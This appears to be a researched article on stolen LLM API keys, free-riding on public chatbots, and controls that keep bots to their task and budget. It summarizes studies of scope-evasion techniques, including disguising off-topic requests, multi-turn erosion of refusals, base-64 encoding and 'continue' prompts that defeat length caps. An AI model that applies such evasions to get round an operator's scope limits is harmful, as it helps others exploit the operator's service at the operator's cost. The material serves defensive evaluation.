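At Brucato's worst-case rate of $1,920 an hour, a key that expires after one hour limits the loss to $1,920. A spending cap with $500 left limits it to $500, but reaching the cap also cuts off the owner's application. An alert set well below the cap gives the owner time to replace the key before that happens.

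Unit 42 recommends spending limits and short-lived keys. It also suggests accepting requests only from the company's own network where the service allows this, so that an outside reseller could not use a stolen key. Microsoft advises Azure customers to check code for keys before publishing it, replace keys regularly and move important applications to a sign-in system that gives each user or program only the permissions it needs.

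That last measure also protects the spending cap. Unit 42 warns that attackers with a privileged developer account can create new keys, remove billing limits and turn off usage alerts. A cap therefore helps only if the stolen credentials can't be used to change it.

### Secretly giving resellers a weaker model

A reseller whose account is blocked knows to open another one. *The trick when you catch Russian hackers re-selling your LLM tokens*, an undated social media post that survives as a copy, suggests leaving the account open and secretly answering its requests with Llama 8B, a small open-weight model. It argues that it is "much worse to get bad tokens (sometimes!) than no tokens at all". The post gives no evidence that anyone has tried this.

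The idea has some appeal because a small model costs less to run, and the reseller's customers might complain or leave before the reseller discovers the cause. But Unit 42 says that transfer stations may already send customers' prompts to inferior models, so buyers may be used to uneven quality.

A reseller could also test for the switch. If the weaker model answers each of five test questions correctly 40% of the time, it will get all five right only about 1% of the time. Switching only some requests to the weaker model would be harder to detect, but would also let the reseller keep selling good answers.

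The greater problem is the harm to honest people. A customer whom the detector flags by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why, and could not appeal a hidden decision. If the reseller is using a stolen key, the key's owner may still be using it too, and could get the weaker model while paying for the better one. Some of the reseller's customers are developers who might put the bad code into their own products. Replacing a stolen key and telling its owner avoids these harms and stops the bill from growing.

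## Keeping a chatbot to its task and its budget

The owner of a stolen key can shut out the thief by replacing it, but a company with a chatbot on its public website has invited strangers to use it. The company can only limit what they use the chatbot for and how much they use it. Scope control is any measure that keeps an application's model to its intended subjects and tasks. Quotas and budgets limit the amount of use, whatever the subject.

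Suppose an airline runs a support bot for bookings, baggage and delays, and a visitor asks it to reverse a linked list in Python. In Nik Kale's words, such a system "authenticates the session, not the intent." The airline's server can confirm that the visitor has a valid chat session, and perhaps a ticket, but neither is relevant to whether the airline should answer.

### One request and eight controls

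Assume that the bot runs on a model with Claude Opus 5.5's prices, that its system prompt has 3,000 tokens billed at full price, and that the answer, with code, explanation and examples, has 2,000. Without any controls, the answer costs the airline 5.2 cents. An airline that used every common control would apply them roughly in this order:

1. Login. The airline asks for an account or a booking reference. This keeps out a visitor who has neither, but a passenger with a ticket can still ask for code. It also keeps out people with a question about a flight they haven't booked yet.
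2. Rate limit. A limit of 20 messages a day lets this one through, because it is the visitor's first.
3. Input classifier. A small, separate model compares the message with a description of the bot's job. If it labels the message off-topic, the server sends a fixed refusal without running the large model, and the airline pays almost nothing.
4. System prompt. If the message reaches the large model, an instruction to discuss only travel may lead it to refuse. The airline still pays about 1.3 cents, nearly all of it for the model to read the prompt.
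5. Trained refusal. The airline can also train the model itself to refuse other subjects. A refusal costs about the same, but depends less on the wording of the prompt.
6. Answer-length cap. A cap of 300 tokens cuts off most of the explanation. The function itself takes about ten lines, so the visitor still gets it.
7. Output check. A second classifier, or a simple rule that looks for program code, examines the answer before the visitor receives it. This can stop the code, but the airline has already paid to generate it.
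8. Budget alarm. Five cents does not set it off. The alarm only helps if the visitor, or a program, sends thousands of such requests.

A length cap can raise the bill. A visitor who wants all 2,000 tokens can get them in seven parts by repeatedly typing "continue". The model processes the system prompt and the growing conversation again for each part, so the answer costs about 15 cents at full input prices, nearly three times as much as without the cap.

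### How well a system prompt holds

A system prompt is the easiest scope control to write, but training only makes a model likely to follow it, and that likelihood varies greatly between models.

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 21 single-purpose bots, including a banking assistant, a medical scheduler and a human-resources helper. Their system prompts were much more detailed than the one-line prompt Kale described as typical. Each listed what the bot should and shouldn't do, and included rules for resisting manipulation, a standard refusal and examples.

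The researchers sent each bot 50 genuine questions and 3,351 off-topic ones from a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They had a language model rewrite every off-topic question to resemble the bot's subject without changing its content, a step they call prompt laundering. A second model judged that about 98.6% of the rewritten questions kept their content. The table gives the results in English.

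| Model | Genuine questions answered | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
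| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The two best models kept to their task almost regardless of how off-topic questions were disguised. Of the cheaper models, GPT-4o mini refused more than a third of genuine questions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered nearly all the plain off-topic ones, though it oddly did much better on disguised ones. An operator who picks a small model to save money may therefore get a bot that is easier to misuse.

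Once a chatbot has answered one off-topic question, it also becomes more likely to answer others. Lei and colleagues sent the human-resources bot a disguised question that the model was known to answer, then continued the conversation with other off-topic questions. Llama-3.3's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53.0% for plain off-topic questions and from 68.9% to 2.8% for disguised ones. Mistral (24B) still refused 99% of the plain questions, but its refusal rate for disguised ones fell from 93% to 29%. An operator could limit this effect by starting a fresh conversation whenever an output check finds an off-topic answer.

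The team also tried adding a one-sentence reminder after each user message, telling the model to forget the text above, focus on the system prompt and then respond. With the reminder, Llama-3.3 refused 85.4% of disguised questions, up from 4.2%, and still answered 98.3% of genuine ones. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered only 56.6% of genuine questions, down from 96.7%. When told instead to restate the question in its shortest form before answering, Gemini answered 81.9% of genuine questions and refused 70.6% of disguised ones.

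### Separate classifiers

An input classifier only outputs a score, so it doesn't have to follow the user's instructions. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) built one at Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) and described it in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*. One of their examples is a healthcare-policy chatbot that writes Python on request.

A new bot has no record of real misuse to use as training data, so the team used GPT-4o to generate system prompts, along with on-topic and off-topic messages for each. They trained small classifiers on these pairs to estimate the probability that a message is irrelevant to a given system prompt. Because the classifiers also take the system prompt as input, an operator can use one for a new bot without retraining it.

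On about 17,000 invented pairs that the team had kept out of training, the better classifier caught 99% of off-topic messages, and 99% of the messages it flagged really were off-topic. GPT-4o with only an instruction to refuse off-topic questions caught 97%, with 94% of its refusals correct. The second figure in each case is the precision. The researchers made about as many on-topic messages as off-topic ones, so we can work out how often each method refused a genuine message:

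false-refusal rate = catch rate × (1 − precision) / precision.

This gives about 1% for the classifier and 6% for GPT-4o.

The classifier also takes little computing power to run. It handled 1,919 messages a minute on a Tesla T4, an older graphics processor, so it could check 100,000 in less than an hour. But its accuracy may be lower on messages from real people. It caught 83% of the requests in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests unrelated to a specialized bot's job. A second GovTech classifier, which had done slightly worse on the invented data, caught 99% of them.

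A classifier can check the chatbot's answer as well as the user's question. *Fence* (2026) describes small language models trained to compare both with an operator's definition of the permitted topic. It also suggests that a bank could treat attempts to get code from its chatbot as prompt injection, though a plain request for code isn't prompt injection.

### Training the model to refuse

In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) compared several ways to build refusal into the model or read it from the model's internal state. In one test, they allowed Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, to do six kinds of language task, such as summarizing and judging sentiment. It had to refuse math problems and questions about what a described procedure would return. They then tested it on kinds of task that had not appeared in training.

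Fine-tuning trains the model to answer permitted requests normally and reply "I cannot answer that" to others. Preference training shows the model both replies to each request and rewards the right one. A probe is a small classifier that is trained on the model's internal activity and leaves the model unchanged.

The circuit-breaker method, which other researchers had designed to stop dangerous answers, changes the model's internal representations. Let r(x) be the original model's representation of a request and r′(x) the adjusted model's. Training minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

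‖r(x_a) − r′(x_a)‖² and max(0, cos(r(x_r), r′(x_r))).

The first loss keeps the representation of an accepted request x_a where it was. The second pushes the new representation of a rejected request x_r until it is at right angles to the old one, where the cosine is zero. The model can then no longer process the rejected request normally.

| Method | Permitted tasks refused | Math and procedures refused | Unfamiliar tasks refused |
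|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Fine-tuning worked well on the kinds of task it had covered, but the fine-tuned model refused fewer unfamiliar tasks than a model with only the system prompt. In other tests, Yunis and colleagues found that fine-tuning works best when the examples of forbidden requests are varied. If an airline trained its bot to refuse only requests for code, people might still be able to use it to write essays.

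The probe and circuit breakers generalized better but refused more permitted requests. Circuit breakers also often make the model repeat one token instead of politely declining. A customer refused by mistake would see gibberish, and the operator would pay for it unless the server stopped the answer early.

The researchers then tried seven ways of getting around the restrictions, such as adding a false system prompt to the message or starting with a permitted task. Circuit breakers and the probe resisted these attacks better than the system prompt and fine-tuning, which did poorly, but no method was close to perfect. Encoding the request in base-64, which writes data as plain characters, got past every method, but the answers were mostly generic phrases or invalid text. These answers count as failures to refuse, although a free-rider would have gained nothing from them.

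All these requests stood alone, whereas people usually raise a new subject partway through a conversation. Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA worked on this problem in *CantTalkAboutThis* (2024). They used language models to generate 1,080 conversations in nine fields, including health, travel and banking, and to insert off-topic messages, or distractors. They trained two models on the conversations outside banking, then tested them on banking.

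Distractors written by people were much harder to recognize than generated ones. GPT-4 Turbo, which had no special training, caught 74% of the generated distractors but 53% of about 100 that two experts wrote. A trained 43-billion-parameter model caught 99% of the generated distractors and 75% of the experts'. Another version of that model, trained on conversations from a different generator, caught 95% of the experts' distractors but refused 3.3% of genuine messages.

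The experts' distractors were closer in meaning to the preceding message than the generated ones were. Two-thirds of the generated distractors left the permitted subject, compared with a third of the experts'. The others broke rules about the order of the conversation, its tone or specific forbidden subjects. High scores on generated test data, including GovTech's 99%, may therefore overstate how well a control will work against people.

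### Which findings still apply?

The conclusion that a system prompt is not enough came from tests of small models released in 2023 and 2024. It no longer describes the best models well, since Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused at least 95% of both plain and disguised questions in 2025. Those two models are now more than a year old. There seems to be no comparable public test of the 2026 flagship models, but they would probably do at least as well on the same questions.

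A good prompt on a good model can still fail. Lei and colleagues got GPT-5 and a Claude Opus model to answer a coding question outside their assigned roles by disguising it further, with a method they did not publish. They tried one automatic disguise on every model, but a person can keep rewording a request until something works.

The weakness of cheaper models may matter more in practice, because many support bots use them. Newer small models may be better, so an operator should test the exact model and prompt it plans to use. The finding that human-written distractors are harder than generated ones probably still applies.

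### When nearly all the requests are genuine

As with the search for resellers, an accurate filter can still stop more customers than free-riders. Suppose that 2% of the airline's requests are off-topic, and that a filter catches 95% of them and wrongly blocks 3% of genuine ones. Out of every 1,000 requests:

- 20 are off-topic, and the filter stops 19 of them.
- 980 are genuine, and the filter stops about 29 of them.

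Only 39% of the requests it blocks are off-topic. In general, if b is the off-topic share, d the catch rate and e the false-refusal rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

bd / (bd + (1 − b)e).

This filter stops more free-riders than customers only when off-topic requests make up more than 3.1% of traffic. An operator would need to estimate its own share of off-topic requests from a sample of chats before choosing a filter.

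The next table applies the rates from the experiments to the same 1,000 requests.

| Control | Source | Off-topic requests stopped (of 20) | Genuine requests stopped (of 980) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 43B model, human-written distractors | Sreedhar and colleagues | 19 | 32 |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to refuse | Chua and colleagues | 19 | 61 |
| Separate classifier | Chua and colleagues | 20 | 10 |
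| GPT-5 with a system prompt, disguised questions | Lei and colleagues | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with a system prompt, plain questions | Lei and colleagues | 19 | 2 |

The classifier's precision falls from 99% to about 67% here because the test data had one off-topic message for every genuine one, while the airline has one for every 49 genuine ones. Claude Opus 4.1 does best because it rarely refused a genuine question. But that result is based on two refusals in 1,050 questions. Three reviewers had agreed that all of those questions were clearly on-topic, whereas real customers send vaguer messages.

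If every off-topic answer would have been a 2,000-token program, the 95% filter saves about 99 cents by blocking the 19 free-riders and another 48 cents by not answering the 29 customers, for a total of $1.47. It loses money if turning away a customer costs the airline more than five cents, and one call to a human agent would cost much more than that.

A second check can reduce the number of customers refused by mistake. The airline could send the 48 flagged requests to a stronger model and refuse only those that both checks classify as off-topic. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, the airline would refuse 18 free-riders and one customer. The mistakes would not be fully independent, since both checks are likely to misjudge an unusual message, but even a partly independent check would prevent many mistaken refusals. The airline could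 also have the bot ask how the question relates to the person's trip before refusing, so a genuine customer would only have to send one more message.

### A disguised question and an unusual customer

A visitor who wants the linked-list program can present it as a travel problem by asking how a program would list the flights in an itinerary in reverse order if each flight points to the next one. An input classifier may well pass the message because it is full of words about flights. An output check is more likely to catch the reply, because an airline's support bot almost never needs to send Python. The visitor could ask for the steps in plain English instead, but would then have to write the code.

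Genuine customers can make requests that sound just as strange. A passenger might ask for a letter to an employer explaining a delay, or for help calculating whether a wheelchair battery is within the airline's limit. Someone with a ticket might ask why a calendar program won't read the itinerary file the airline sent. Answering that last question could require code, so a rule against code would block a customer with a real problem. A policy of blocking people after several flagged messages would be most likely to block this same customer, because every follow-up question would be about the file.

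Sometimes the operator has not decided what counts as off-topic, and a classifier can't make that decision for them. Sreedhar and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks about the best beaches nearby just after a bot has confirmed a flight to Miami. They classify the question as a distractor because the bot's job is to book flights. But an airline that sells holidays might want the bot to answer, just as Amazon wants its shopping assistant to answer a question about the weather in Rome. Chua and colleagues also point out that "off-topic" becomes less meaningful as the system prompt becomes more open-ended.

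### Quotas and budgets for people without accounts

A quota can be applied without judging what a request is about, but the server has to recognize returning visitors. It can identify logged-in customers by their accounts. For anonymous visitors, it normally relies on a browser cookie or a network address. Anyone can delete a cookie, and people on the same network often share an address. Shared addresses are a particular problem for an airline, since hundreds of stranded passengers may contact it at once through one airport's Wi-Fi.

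Suppose that each anonymous visitor may have q answers a day, that an answer costs a dollars, and that an outsider can pass for m different visitors. If the airline also sets a daily budget of B dollars for anonymous use, the outsider can cost it at most

min(mqa, B)

a day. With 20 answers at 5.2 cents each, one identity can cost about $1.04. A hundred identities could cost $104, but a budget of $50 would stop them at about half that.

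Outsiders do use many identities. Of the 1,588 connections that Hou and colleagues studied, 304 could choose or rotate between accounts. Each request can then pass the service's checks even though the combined use exceeds one person's limit. Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could read, 58 explicitly banned at least one of the practices they examined, and 57 restricted automated access. The terms did not prevent the projects, though they may help a provider justify closing an account.

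A total budget limits the loss even if the airline can't tell the visitors apart, but the outsider can use it up and leave genuine visitors without a bot for the rest of the day. Separate budgets for anonymous visitors and logged-in customers would at least keep the bot available to the customers. Once the anonymous budget runs out, the airline could show anonymous visitors a list of common questions instead of the bot.

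Limiting the number of requests isn't enough, because requests differ so much in size. *Denial of wallet*, a guide from the security company SecureLayer7, recommends capping both input and output tokens, limiting each user's rate, setting a spending budget and watching for abnormal consumption. An input cap seems especially suitable for a support bot, because few customers need to send more than a few hundred words, while a coding tool has to send files, error messages and its own long instructions. A cap of 1,000 tokens per message would not stop the linked-list question, but it would make the bot poorly suited to running a coding tool. The cap works only if the airline's server stores the conversation itself rather than accepting whatever history the visitor's program supplies.

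### Unbounded consumption and cost harvesting

Two widely used security catalogs cover this problem, but neither has a category that fits it exactly. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, includes "unbounded consumption" among its ten main risks for language-model applications. According to *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, this occurs when an application "allows users to conduct excessive and uncontrolled inferences," which can lead to problems including loss of service, financial losses and model theft. The Japanese translation, *LLM10:2025 無制限の消費 (Unbounded Consumption)*, lists denial of wallet as one example.

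This definition concerns a weakness in the application, so the visitor's motive doesn't matter. A proxy that sends thousands of coding requests through the airline's bot clearly exploits unbounded consumption, but one question about a linked list doesn't, because a single answer is neither excessive nor uncontrolled. An application with perfect quotas could still answer questions on any subject.

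ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems from the US research nonprofit MITRE, defines *Cost Harvesting* by the attacker's purpose. Adversaries push an AI service beyond its normal capacity "with the intent of increasing the cost of services." ATLAS distinguishes this from resource hijacking, in which adversaries use the victim's resources for their own purposes. Cost harvesting is therefore close to denial of wallet, while free-riding is closer to resource hijacking.

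Free-riding and cost harvesting can still look the same in a server log, because one form of cost harvesting, described in MITRE's *Excessive Queries*, uses large numbers of otherwise normal or simple requests. Quotas and budgets work against both. A topic filter is more useful against free-riders, because someone who only wants to run up the bill can ask 10,000 on-topic questions about baggage.

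### Should operators tolerate some misuse?

Some misuse may be worth tolerating because blocking it can do more harm than the misuse itself. In the base-rate example, the 20 off-topic requests cost the airline $1.04, and a filter that prevented most of that loss would turn away 29 customers. Someone also has to build the filter, choose its threshold, and test it again whenever the airline changes its model or starts selling something new. Extra checks can slow down every answer, including those to the 98% of visitors with genuine questions. A company might reasonably do no more than add a sentence about off-topic requests to the system prompt.

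This argument covers only the money spent on tokens. An operator may also want scope control to prevent embarrassing or legally risky answers, such as a car dealer's bot agreeing to sell a Tahoe for $1. A bank or a clinic has more reason to accept false refusals than a shop whose bot gives harmless off-topic answers, such as poems.

A stronger objection is that tolerance depends on users stopping on their own. Someone typing into a chat window will stop after a few answers, but a proxy connected to a coding tool won't. If a proxy sent the airline 10,000 requests a day on top of the usual 1,000, at 5.2 cents each, the additional cost would be about $520 a day. The chat format offers little protection, since 210 of the connections Hou and colleagues studied turned a model's ordinary text into the structured commands that tools need.

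The proxy also reverses the base-rate result, because off-topic requests now outnumber genuine ones by about ten to one. The same filter would stop about 9,500 off-topic requests while still blocking 29 customers. An airline could therefore leave the filter off on ordinary days and turn it on when traffic rises sharply without a matching rise in bookings or delays, but it would need to have built and tested the filter beforehand.

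The two positions are compatible if the operator allows off-topic questions but limits volume. If the airline budgets $50 a day for anonymous visitors, free-riders without accounts can cost it at most about $1,500 a month. The airline can weigh that amount, and the risk that the bot will be unavailable once the budget runs out, against the price of a filter and the customers the filter would turn away.
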